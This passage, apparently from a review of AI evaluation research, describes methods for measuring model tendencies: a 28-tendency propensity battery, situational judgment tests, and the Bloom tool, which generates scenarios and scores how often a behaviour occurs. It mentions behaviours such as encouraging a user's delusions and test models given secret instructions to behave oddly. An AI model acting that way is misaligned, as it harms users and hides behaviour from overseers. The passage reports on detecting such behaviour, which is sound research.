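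This programme includes questionnaires about chatbots' own behaviour and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which provides tests for 28 tendencies. The battery has items for ten contexts per tendency, many of them high-risk settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. The tendencies, though, come mostly from research on people and include the Big Five and ten human values. In each item, the model chooses among the right action, an action that an overly biased model would take, and an option that is wrong for another reason.

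The scoring rule assumes that a model succeeds on an item when its tendency lies within a certain range. An adviser, for instance, can be too cautious or too reckless. GPT-4o generated the items and their intended ranges. To check the items, though not any model's tendencies, GPT-5.1 then estimated the ranges without seeing GPT-4o's. Their ranges matched exactly on 30.5 per cent of 8,374 items and differed by at most one level at each end on 83.2 per cent.

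*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which introduced the method, measured models after prompting them to show a tendency at levels from −3 to +3. GPT-4o's estimated introversion was −1.94 when it was prompted for −2, but 1.44, with a standard error of 1.96, when it was prompted for −3. The best argument for measuring tendencies is that the estimates can improve predictions. Romero and colleagues report that estimates of one tendency, answering without the necessary information, improved predictions on tests with many unanswerable questions.

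*Measure what Matters* (2025) gives models situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and ask for a response. Scores from repeated runs agreed closely, with intraclass correlations above 0.86, while personas consistently changed the models' behaviour. This agreement therefore applies to new runs of the same persona, not to new contexts.

Researchers can also count how often a behaviour occurs instead of measuring traits. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, built at Anthropic. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One AI model then invents scenarios, another simulates the user and any software tools, and a third scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

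In a test with ten models that had secret instructions to behave oddly, the tool distinguished nine from their normal versions. Claude Opus 4.1's scores also correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. Scenarios with extreme average scores gave steady results when repeated, while those with middling averages could score high on one run and low on another. A model can therefore be predictable in most situations and erratic in a few, which a single reliability coefficient would not show.

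This approach needs no assumption about an inner trait, so it avoids many of the problems with questionnaires. It still has to sample contexts, and the tool invents scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so a rate of 30 per cent does not mean that 30 per cent of ordinary conversations would show it. The results also depend on which model plays the user. For one odd behaviour, the altered model and the normal one differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, and by about 6 points when the other models did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses the tool to publish the full configuration with every result.
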